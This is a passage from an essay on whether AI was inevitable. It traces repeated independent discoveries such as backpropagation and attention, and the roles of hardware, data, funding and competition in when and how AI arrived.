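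The integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip, also had two inventors. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had one working in September 1958. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor wrote down his own version in January 1959, two months before Texas Instruments announced Kilby's. Kilby joined his components with fine gold wires, which was impractical for mass production. Noyce laid the connections on the surface of the silicon, and manufacturers adopted his design. It depended on a method of making flat transistors that his colleague Jean Hoerni had only just developed, so Noyce's version came almost as soon as it was possible.

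### Machines that learn from mistakes

In 1943 the neurologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell. It adds up its inputs and produces a 1 if the total passes a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. They showed that networks of such cells can carry out logical operations, but their cells didn't learn. In 1948 Turing proposed networks that could learn, in a report that went unpublished for twenty years.

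Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, worked on the perceptron from 1957. His best-known machine learned to classify pictures viewed through a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff built a rival called ADALINE, a box with sixteen switches for entering a pattern and knobs for adjusting the connections. The two groups knew each other. Widrow later recalled testing the machines together, and said that his learned each pattern in a moment and remembered it, while Rosenblatt's took longer and then forgot. *Backstory of Backpropagation*, an essay that retells this from interviews with the pioneers, describes their methods in detail.

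Each group could train only one layer of connections. Rosenblatt wired his first layer at random and trained the second, while Widrow and Hoff trained the first and fixed the second. A network with a single trained layer can't learn some very simple rules, such as "one or the other but not both". Both groups tried for years to train two layers together and failed. Widrow said they would have given their "eye teeth" for the method that eventually worked.

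### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is a method for training neural networks. A network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the output is right. In a network with several layers, an early weight affects the output only through the layers after it, so it is hard to tell how much that weight contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation works this out by starting from the mistake and going backwards through the layers.

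Take a network with only two weights, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. An input of 1 becomes *h* = *a* × 1 = 2 in the middle and *y* = *b* × *h* = 6 at the end. Suppose the right answer is 5, and measure the error as

E = ½(y − 5)²

At *y* = 6, the error rises at a rate of 1 with *y*. A small rise in *b* raises *y* by *h* times as much, so the rate for *b* is 1 × 2 = 2. A small rise in *h* raises *y* by *b* times as much, so the rate for *h* is 1 × 3 = 3. Because the input is 1, the rate for *a* is also 3. The computer then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, here by a hundredth of its rate. With *a* at 1.97 and *b* at 2.98, the output is 5.87, which is closer to 5. The computer trains the network by repeating these steps many times.

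The calculation uses only the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Its great advantage is that a single backward pass finds the rates for all the weights together. Changing each weight slightly and running the network again would take a million runs for every adjustment of a network with a million weights. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a backward pass typically takes two or three times as much computation as running the network once, and always less than six times as much.

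People in unrelated fields kept finding the reverse mode of differentiation. Engineers who planned the paths of rockets and aircraft had a version by 1960 or 1961, and Stuart Dreyfus derived it from the chain rule alone in 1962, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) records. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) describes other discoveries. G. M. Ostrovskii found the method in about 1965 while modelling chemical processes, and a group designing electronic circuits used it in the same decade. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, thought of it in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Bert Speelpenning came to it in 1980 through software that writes other software. Griewank himself found it again in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function for which it wouldn't work efficiently.

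Neural network researchers discovered backpropagation, a method for training the networks, more than once. Paul Werbos, a Harvard student, had it by about 1971, David Parker and David Rumelhart each reached it in 1982, and Yann LeCun published a version in France in 1985. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and Werbos's work went largely unnoticed until Parker came across it. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. Hinton has since confirmed that many people invented it before them, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

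Backpropagation is the best evidence in AI's history that a step did not depend on the particular people who made it. At least eight people or groups reached the same mathematics, most of them without knowing of the others and for quite different purposes. They shared little except calculus and access to computers. If any three of them had worked on something else, somebody would still have had backpropagation by the mid-1980s.

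### Why so many people missed or ignored it

It is harder to explain why the first builders of neural networks didn't find backpropagation. It needs units whose output changes smoothly. If a unit can output only 0 or 1, a tiny change to a weight usually does nothing, so there is no rate of change to pass backwards. Widrow and Hoff had half of the answer, since they already adjusted their single layer by following the slope of the error, but they kept the all-or-nothing units. Rosenblatt, who was on speaking terms with them, had the other half. He discussed smooth units in his 1962 book but never followed the slope.

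*Backstory of Backpropagation* offers several guesses, the most likely being bad luck. The next is that McCulloch and Pitts had persuaded everyone that real nerve cells are all-or-nothing. This guess matters for any argument from repeated attempts. Suppose each of five teams has a 20% chance of solving a problem. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But if they all take the same mistaken assumption from a shared literature, they tend to fail together, and the chance that all five fail can be as high as 80%, the same as for one team.

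Having the method was not enough either. Werbos told an interviewer in 1993 that his committee at Harvard first doubted it would work. One of the doubters, Yu-Chi Ho, had co-written a textbook on control theory that some people now cite as an early source of backpropagation. When Werbos wrote out a simpler version, the committee told him it was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He asked Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, for support, but Minsky refused to contradict the biologists about nerve cells. Werbos finally used the method to forecast nationalism from political data, and it first appeared in print in a manual for statistical software. This is Werbos's side of an old grievance, but a researcher he lent his thesis to in 1975 has admitted letting it get buried on his desk.

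Even people who later championed backpropagation doubted it at first. When Rumelhart described it in 1982, Hinton told him why it wouldn't work and spent the next few years on another kind of network. None of his ten students would program it, so he did it himself over a weekend. Interest rose after 1986 but then fell, because support-vector machines did better at reading handwritten digits, which had been backpropagation's showpiece. Backpropagation came to dominate AI only after 2012.

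Some of this delay was reasonable. Minsky said that the method typically took 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. If he was right, the missing prerequisite was cheap computing, and people would have gained little by listening to Werbos in 1974. But the computers can't explain the whole delay, since Rumelhart's examples of the mid-1980s were small enough to run on much older machines. Someone was very likely to find the mathematics, but its adoption depended on fashion and equipment, and a few more curious readers might have brought the work forward by several years.

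### Networks for pictures and for language

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so once it can recognize an edge in one corner, it can recognize one anywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan described such a network in 1980, drawing on what physiologists had learned about the visual cortex of cats. Alex Waibel and colleagues used a similar idea for speech in 1987, and Yann LeCun trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits in 1989. LeCun knew of Fukushima's work, so these researchers were mostly building on each other's work.

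For language, researchers long preferred recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and keep a running summary. In a long sentence, that summary is a bottleneck. Attention avoids it by letting the network use every earlier word directly. The network scores each word for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the words in those proportions. If two words score 2 and 0, their shares are e²/(e² + 1) and 1/(e² + 1), or 88% and 12%.

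Alex Graves used a form of attention in 2013 to generate handwriting. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published the translation method that made attention popular. The next month, teams at Facebook and DeepMind each described networks that looked up items in a memory in much the same way. By then many people were evidently capable of developing attention, though they all worked in one small field and read each other's papers.

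In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, which drops the running summary and relies on attention to relate words to one another. During training it can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips. Nobody else is known to have produced the same design, so the transformer is a singleton. It may also be a multiple that publication cut short, as Merton would have suspected. A month earlier, a Facebook team had published a translation system that also used attention without recurrence, though it relied on convolution as well. With rivals that close, something similar seems more likely to have taken a few years than decades if the Google team had not published.

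Pre-training, in which a network first learns to predict ordinary text and then adapts to a task, did not depend on the transformer. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder got good results from it with recurrent networks in early 2018, as did a team at the Allen Institute for AI, some months before OpenAI released its first GPT model. But in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that recurrent networks predicted text about as well as transformers near the start of a passage and fell behind further on. Without the transformer, there would probably still have been large language models, though later or weaker ones.

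### Scaling laws and reasoning models

The same study by Kaplan and colleagues is famous for its scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it grows. For a language model with *N* weights and enough training data, they found that the error *L* follows

L = (c/N)^0.076

where *c* is a constant. Doubling *N* multiplies the error by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, so each doubling cuts it by about 5%. This gave companies a reason to spend large sums on a bigger model before they knew what it would be able to do.

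Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had reported laws of this form in December 2017 for translation, language, images and speech. They had used mainly older kinds of network for language, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the transformer. Researchers at MIT published a related result in 2019. These were separate measurements, but Kaplan's team cited Hestness's, and one of its members, Dario Amodei, had worked at Baidu in 2014 and 2015. Anyone with enough computing power to train networks of many sizes could have found the same pattern, but few people had that much before about 2012.

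In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Developers usually give such a model problems with answers that a computer can check, let it try each one several times, and adjust its weights to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning and didn't publish its method, but on 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, each released a model that matched o1 on several tests.

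DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods. Each found that it was enough to reward correct final answers, without searching through a tree of possible steps or having a second model grade every step, as many outsiders had guessed o1 did. With this kind of training, one of DeepSeek's models went from solving 16% of the problems in an American mathematics competition to 71%. The two companies' reports came out together, so neither can have copied the finding from the other's report. This is some evidence that the simple method was the natural one to find.

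DeepSeek did know from OpenAI that such training worked. Knowing that something can be done is a large hint, as it was for the chemists who looked for phosphorus after Brand had found it. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. It would quite possibly have succeeded alone, but more slowly.

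### The steps side by side

| Step | Who and when | Did they know of each other? | How long it had been possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for a programmable computer | Babbage 1834, Ludgate 1909, Torres Quevedo 1914 | Ludgate apparently not at first | About 30 years |
| Definition of computation | Church, Turing, Post 1936 | Post knew of Church | About 5 years |
| Logic of switching circuits | Nakashima, Shannon, Shestakov 1935–1941 | Apparently not | About 80 years |
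| Working digital computer | Six teams, 1940–1945 | Some did | 20 years with tubes, 100 with relays |
| Transistor | Bell Labs 1947, Mataré and Welker 1948 | No | A few years |
| Integrated circuit | Kilby 1958, Noyce 1959 | Apparently not | A few years |
| Trainable artificial neuron | Rosenblatt 1957, Widrow and Hoff 1960 | Yes | About 15 years |
| Backpropagation | At least eight people or groups, 1960–1987 | Mostly not | 10 years or more |
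| Convolutional network | Fukushima 1980, Waibel 1987, LeCun 1989 | Largely | 10 to 20 years |
| Attention | Graves 2013, Bahdanau 2014, others 2014 | Largely | A few years |
| Transformer | Google 2017 | No known duplicate | Under 3 years |
| Scaling laws | Baidu 2017, MIT 2019, OpenAI 2020 | Yes | About 5 years |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI 2024, DeepSeek and Moonshot 2025 | The Chinese companies knew of o1 | 1 or 2 years |

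Nearly every step has more than one name beside it, a higher proportion than the 38% that Potter found among major inventions. The comparison somewhat overstates how often steps towards AI were repeated, because a list of steps leaves out whatever nobody found, and "working digital computer" is broad enough to cover six different machines. The waits also became shorter, from decades for most of the early steps to a few years or less for the latest. More people were working on AI, and they had more money and faster machines.

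At the same time, the duplicates became less independent. The most isolated people, such as Zuse, Mataré and Welker, and Linnainmaa, all made their discoveries before 1990. Secrecy, war and divisions between academic fields kept them apart. Researchers now post their papers online, where rivals can read them within a day. The lack of independent duplicates since 2014 is therefore little evidence either way about whether the recent steps were hard to reach.

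### How far the laboratories are independent

By late 2026 several companies had models at nearly the same level. Hong reported that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 166 and 169. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses a separate index, ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. On cybersecurity, the best model that anyone can download was six or seven months behind the leaders.

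This is strong evidence that no single company is now indispensable. If one company had closed in 2025, the others would have built much the same thing within months. It is much weaker evidence that AI would have come about without what the companies share. Amodei, Kaplan and others who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI and worked on o1. The companies train similar networks on similar text and rely on a few suppliers for their chips. Kang and Bekkers linked similar inventions to shared meetings, and researchers at these companies share much more than that.

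Statisticians have a formula for how much *n* related observations are worth. If the correlation between any two of them is *r*, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten laboratories with no connection (*r* = 0) would count as ten. With *r* at 0.5 they count as 1.8, and with *r* at 0.8 as only 1.2. Nobody has measured *r* for AI laboratories, but it is surely closer to 0.8 than to zero.

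Whitty expects independent duplicates in mathematics to become rarer wherever a proof needs very large machinery, because the few people who can use it tend to coordinate. Training a leading AI model also takes large machinery, in this case physical, but AI companies are rivals, so they keep duplicating each other's work, though they draw on the same methods. If the eight researchers at Google had not invented the transformer in 2017, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek would all have had to do without it until someone else invented it.

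## How hardware, data and money set the date and the form

The transformer succeeded partly because it suited the graphics chips that its inventors already had. Hooker (2020) calls this kind of success winning the "hardware lottery", meaning that a research idea succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but most of them didn't take deep networks seriously until about 2012. Hooker attributes this delay largely to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. A CPU carries out instructions more or less one at a time and fetches data from memory through a single channel. Training a neural network mainly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Thousands of those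 multiplications could run at once, because none depends on another's result, but a CPU does most of them in turn.

Some researchers understood the problem by the early 1980s, and several groups later built special chips for neural networks, but none lasted. Developing a new chip takes two or three years and, by a 2019 estimate, $30–80 million, and these chips had no mass market to pay for the next version. Hardware was only one reason for the long delay, but it explains why networks stayed small.

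### Chips for video games

The chips that neural networks needed were developed for video games. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can calculate most of them separately, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) contains hundreds of small processors working side by side. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let people use its GPUs for other calculations. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not AI. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's shares had lost 70% of their value, though the financial crisis must have contributed. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

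In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used Nvidia's CUDA to train a network that recognized speech. Hinton told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

Networks also needed examples to learn from. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began to collect ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She found the pictures with Google's image search and took the categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words. Her team calculated that students would need more than 18 years to check the labels, but the work took two years because Amazon had recently opened Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay. The finished set had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. When it drew little interest, Li turned part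 of it into an annual contest. Support-vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with only slight improvements.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the contest with a convolutional network now called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports that the network had eight trainable layers, 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million weights. Training it on 1.2 million images took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for gamers. The right label was among its five best guesses 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Yann LeCun's 1998 network had a similar design but only 60,000 weights.

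Other researchers could have taken the team's place. Hooker cites researchers who ran neural networks on graphics chips in 2004 and 2006, before CUDA was in general use, and a Swiss group that was using the chips to win image contests by 2011. The chips were harder to replace, but mainly because they were cheap. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to pick out cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs. A rich company, but not a university group, could therefore have trained large networks without chips made for gamers.

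### Text and factories made for other purposes

Language models relied even more than AlexNet on material made for other purposes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, mostly on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended to each other. A public imitation of that collection has about 9 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Later developers used scrapes of most of the public web. The people who wrote those pages were arguing, selling things or explaining how to fix things, and hardly any of them imagined they were producing training data.

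AI also depended on chip factories that other customers had paid for. By one estimate, building a chip factory cost $7 billion in 2017. Nvidia's entire stock market value had been less than $10 billion five years earlier. No AI project of the twentieth century could have paid for such a factory. Military and aerospace programmes, including the Minuteman missile and the Apollo spacecraft, bought most of the first integrated circuits, and the average price of a circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to a little over $2 in 1968. Businesses, home computer users and, later, mobile phone buyers then paid for successive generations of factories.

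### Moore's law as a forecast and a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. This observed trend is called Moore's law, though it is not a law of nature.

Moore's law also became a timetable. Making a new generation of chips requires new lenses, chemicals, machines and design software from dozens of companies, and a company that has its part ready two years early earns nothing from it. From 1992 the American industry, and later an international group, published roadmaps that set out what each part of the process had to achieve by which year. Companies could invest because they expected the others to keep to the schedule. Physics allowed chips to improve this quickly but didn't require it, and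 keeping up the pace took ever more researchers.

The date depends heavily on the pace. At two years each, about twenty doublings fit between 1971 and 2012. If companies had settled for a doubling every three years, chips like those of 2012 would have come in the early 2030s.

Moore's law eventually made large neural networks affordable, but for a time it also held them back by discouraging people from building hardware for them. Suppose engineers in 1990 planned a neural-network chip four times as fast as an ordinary one and needed three years to make it. By then ordinary chips would have become 2.8 times as fast, so the special chip would be only 1.4 times as fast as the ordinary chips then on sale. As Hooker points out, waiting for the next general-purpose chip was usually the better choice.

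### What the funding collapses delayed

AI researchers also depended on a few government agencies for money, and these agencies sometimes lost patience. In 1966 an official American committee reported that machine translation had achieved little, and funding for it largely stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from a laboratory in Edinburgh. At about the same time, Congress required the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, to fund only work with a direct military use.

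Many histories call the years after 1974 the first "AI winter". *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, disputes this, citing growth in the membership of the main American society for AI researchers from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so the leading laboratories may well have suffered while the field as a whole grew.

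The collapse of the late 1980s followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best known, at the computer maker DEC, started with 480 rules for configuring customers' orders. DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Governments joined in because they feared a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers. In 1983 DARPA began a large programme of its own and promised, among other things, a self-driving vehicle.

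Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* explains that companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other firms could afford that. DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of 1987. Interest in AI then declined for about two decades in the United States and Britain, although funding rose in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

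These lean years probably delayed AI by less than their full length, because most of the lost money had supported symbolic AI, in which people write the knowledge and rules into the program. The main textbooks of the boom covered only this approach, and one of them dismissed neural networks in two sentences. After the collapse, DARPA moved money towards fast numerical computing, which neural networks would later need. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* says that the loss of faith in the old methods "created space for new ideas".

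More money for neural networks in the 1980s would not have produced AlexNet in that decade. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do at most about 1.9 billion calculations a second, while the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet could do about 3 trillion. The training took the cards five or six days and would have taken the Cray roughly 25 years. Steadier funding might have produced more trained people and better data, so that somebody was ready when chips became fast enough. That could have saved a few years in the 2000s, but probably not decades.

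### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that cheap computing decided which AI methods succeeded. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, then stops helping, and a simpler method that makes better use of computing power overtakes theirs. He calls the lesson bitter because the researchers' expertise turns out to matter so little.

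Sutton gives four examples. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples displaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes. He calls the falling price of computing the "ultimate reason" for this pattern.

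If he is right, AI researchers could succeed without a rare insight by continuing to try general methods as computing became cheaper. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute for GPT-4 existed by about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it, which fits this view. They don't show their working, but the date is plausible. Nvidia began selling its A100 chips in 2020, and by outside estimates the training used about 25,000 of them for three months. The images used to train AlexNet were available from 2009 and its graphics cards from late 2010, so it too came within two years of its last prerequisite.

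Both gaps look short partly because they start from the release of the chips that the winners used, and people rarely use old chips for record-breaking work. Krizhevsky might have managed with more cards of an older model. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so it required both enough chips and somebody who believed that the result would be worth the money. The scaling laws of 2020 gave OpenAI grounds to believe it.

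Sutton also chose his examples in hindsight, and all of them are successes. He takes the supply of computing for granted and says little about what kind it will be. Hooker's evidence suggests that cheap computing most helps the methods that suit the cheap hardware. The two views are compatible if falling prices made it very likely that some general method would win, and chip design influenced which one did.

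### How much came from a few algorithms

Better algorithms also reduce the compute a model needs. An earlier study estimated that they cut it by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. That would seem to give clever ideas a much larger role than Sutton allows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

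They first took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer features one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer features reduced the compute needed by less than half. The combined saving in compute from all the changes they tested, including the switch from an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, to the transformer, was a factor of only 7.9.

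They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a total gain of about 3,360, which is roughly the product of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
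- 3.7 from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022
- 2.6 from everything else

The first two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the natural one for factors that multiply.

The extrapolation is very long, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights and the budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger than those used to test the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an earlier version of the result as "heroically extrapolating". A small error in the slope would change the factor of 352 a good deal, and few people have tried to find the best way to train a very large LSTM. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and it fits OpenAI researchers' finding that recurrent networks fall behind in long passages.

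Data may explain much of what remains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of seven public recipes and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. All the recipes were transformers, so this doesn't conflict with Gundlach's result. Patel and Han add that newer recipes may help mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment on small models can't detect.

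If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, then hardware influences which ideas people discover as well as which ones prove useful. A researcher who tried a transformer on the computers of 1995 would have seen a modest improvement at best, and might have abandoned the design.

### What a shortfall in compute costs

One can estimate how long a missing advantage would have delayed AI. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every *d* years, and a project needs *k* times more than it can afford, the wait is

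t = d × log₂(k)

Closing a tenfold shortfall takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so with a doubling time of 2.5 years the wait is about 8 years. That doubling time is close to the 2.46 years in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an older study of graphics chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023, which shortens the wait to a little under 6 years.

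| Shortfall | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| 100 times | 11 years | 17 years | 33 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 25 years | 50 years |

The newer figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years and covers only 2023 to 2025. During that period, performance per dollar hardly changed for a year and a half and then roughly doubled. The older figure is better for asking what would have happened in 2012.

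The calculation holds the budget fixed, but budgets have changed more than prices. Training costs for the leading models have been growing 3.5-fold a year. Together with cheaper chips and longer training runs, this spending has raised their compute fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate companies make up a tenfold shortfall in about 17 months. But they were willing to spend so much only because earlier models had worked. Before 2012, hardly anyone would have multiplied a neural-network budget by ten, so the calculation's longer waits are more realistic for that period.

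It also assumes that algorithms don't improve and that chips improve at the same rate whatever happens. The second assumption is doubtful if history had gone very differently. Without video games, for example, chips would have had fewer customers, and their prices might have fallen more slowly.

### Which accidents mattered

Video games probably made AI arrive earlier by creating demand for graphics chips. Estimates of how much faster these chips were than CPUs vary widely. Understanding AI says hundreds of times, while engineers at Intel, which sold the rival CPUs, measured an average of 2.5 times in 2010. If they were about ten times faster, working without them would have delayed a university group by some 8 years. Google would have been delayed less, since it could afford 16,000 cores. Film studios, engineers and scientists also wanted parallel chips, so some version of the GPU would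 very likely have existed without games.

ImageNet probably mattered less. Neural networks were already doing well at speech recognition by 2009, and that success would have drawn people to them even if Li had listened to her mentor and dropped ImageNet. The transformer may have mattered more. By Gundlach's figures, a company with 2023's budget and only LSTMs would have needed 14 years of chip improvements to make up a 352-fold shortfall, or between three and four years if spending had also kept rising as it did. Both estimates assume that nobody would have found a substitute for the transformer, which seems unlikely.

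The form of AI owes more to these borrowed inputs. Accelerators, chips that multiply tables of numbers efficiently, favoured neural networks. Since 2012 the networks have also influenced the chips, because companies now design chips for the networks that sell. Hooker describes capsule networks, a different design for recognizing images, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on accelerators. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about alternatives to the transformer, but grants that the hardware lottery also speeds up research on designs that suit the available chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), however, argues that researchers can influence hardware design too, by writing programs for chips that don't yet exist.

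Some kind of learning from examples was probably hard to avoid, even with different chips. In the 1980s, rule-based expert systems had the favoured programming languages, most of the money and their own line of computers. They failed because people had to write and maintain every rule, and a faster chip would not have helped with that.

It is less certain that AI would have learned from human text, because that depended on people putting so much writing where anyone could copy it. Without the public web, developers might have turned to libraries. Google has scanned more than 40 million books, which at 100,000 tokens each would come to 4 trillion tokens, over ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A model trained on books would have learned less from conversation and computer code, and publishers could have blocked the use of their books more easily than millions of scattered website owners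 could block the use of their pages. Developers might then have relied more on video, or on trial and error, as the Go programs did, though trial and error works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

None of these accidents could have prevented AI alone, because each only changed the price of something people could also get another way. A lasting halt in chip improvement could have prevented it, since training GPT-4 on a Cray-2 would have taken about 300 million years. But such a halt would have required a physical barrier, or the loss of nearly all the customers, from armies to telephone buyers, who paid for the factories.

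## Whether competition forces the knowledge to be used

Cheap chips and a good design make AI possible, but somebody still has to decide to build it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland in which an invention opens a door and people then choose whether to walk through it. Anyone who thinks AI was inevitable has to explain why somebody would always decide to build it, and the usual explanation is competition.

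### Three meanings of technological determinism

In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber pointed out that people use "technological determinism" for three different ideas. In what he called normative accounts, technology appears to run society because people have come to care more about efficiency and productivity than about their political or ethical aims. In nomological accounts, the laws of nature and existing technology determine what happens next, regardless of what anybody wants. The third idea, unintended consequences, is only that inventions have effects nobody planned, such as the suburbs that grew up around the car.

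Bimber thought that only nomological accounts should be called determinist. If technology runs society because people worship efficiency, they could stop, and a consequence can be unplanned without being inevitable. By this standard Barnett and colleagues are only partly determinists. They attribute the course of technology to "hard physical constraints", which is a nomological idea, but also to "unavoidable economic incentives". Incentives aren't nomological, because they work only on people who want what they offer. Barnett and colleagues therefore have to show that people can't escape them.

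Allan Dafoe, also a political scientist, suggested in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) how competition might force groups to use a technology, through a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. States and companies compete, and some technologies make a group richer or more dangerous to its neighbours. A group that adopts them tends to grow, while the others copy it, fall behind or lose their independence. In time nearly every surviving group uses the technology, even if most of them would rather that nobody did. Dafoe thinks this helps explain why historians disagree about determinism. Those who study one factory over ten years see people making choices, but the effect of competition on which choices survive becomes visible in studies of the whole world over five centuries.

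How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that groups with a technology grow faster than the rest by a fraction *s* each year, and that they start with 1% of the world's wealth. The ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1 + *s* every year, so they own half of the total when

(1 + s)ᵗ = 99

With an advantage of 2% a year this takes 232 years, and with 20% it takes 25. A group that gives up a small advantage can therefore survive for a very long time. The starting 1% matters too, because competition can't select a technology that nobody uses. Competition explains the spread of gunpowder much better than its invention, although people who expect an advantage will go looking for one.

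Some evidence supports Dafoe's mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. They think fear of attack or coercion made leaders hurry. But most countries were adopting technologies invented elsewhere, so this is better evidence about how technology spreads than about how it originates.

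Competition should force a group to use the knowledge when the advantage is large and comes soon, and when no alternative works nearly as well. It should fail to do so where a ruler has no serious rivals, or where the technology hurts its users about as much as it helps them. It can also fail when rivals can watch one another closely enough to keep an agreement. These conditions depend on what people want and whom they fear, so if the inevitability claim relies on competition, both demand and knowledge drive the process. Two worlds with the same physics and chips could differ over AI because one had a single government and the other had two hundred.

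### The cases for competition

Barnett and colleagues support their view with examples of technologies that governments tried and failed to control. From the 1770s Britain banned the export of textile machinery, and for a time it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning mill, and by the end of 1790 he had one working in Rhode Island. Smugglers took other machines to mainland Europe. Parliament repealed the last of the bans in 1843.

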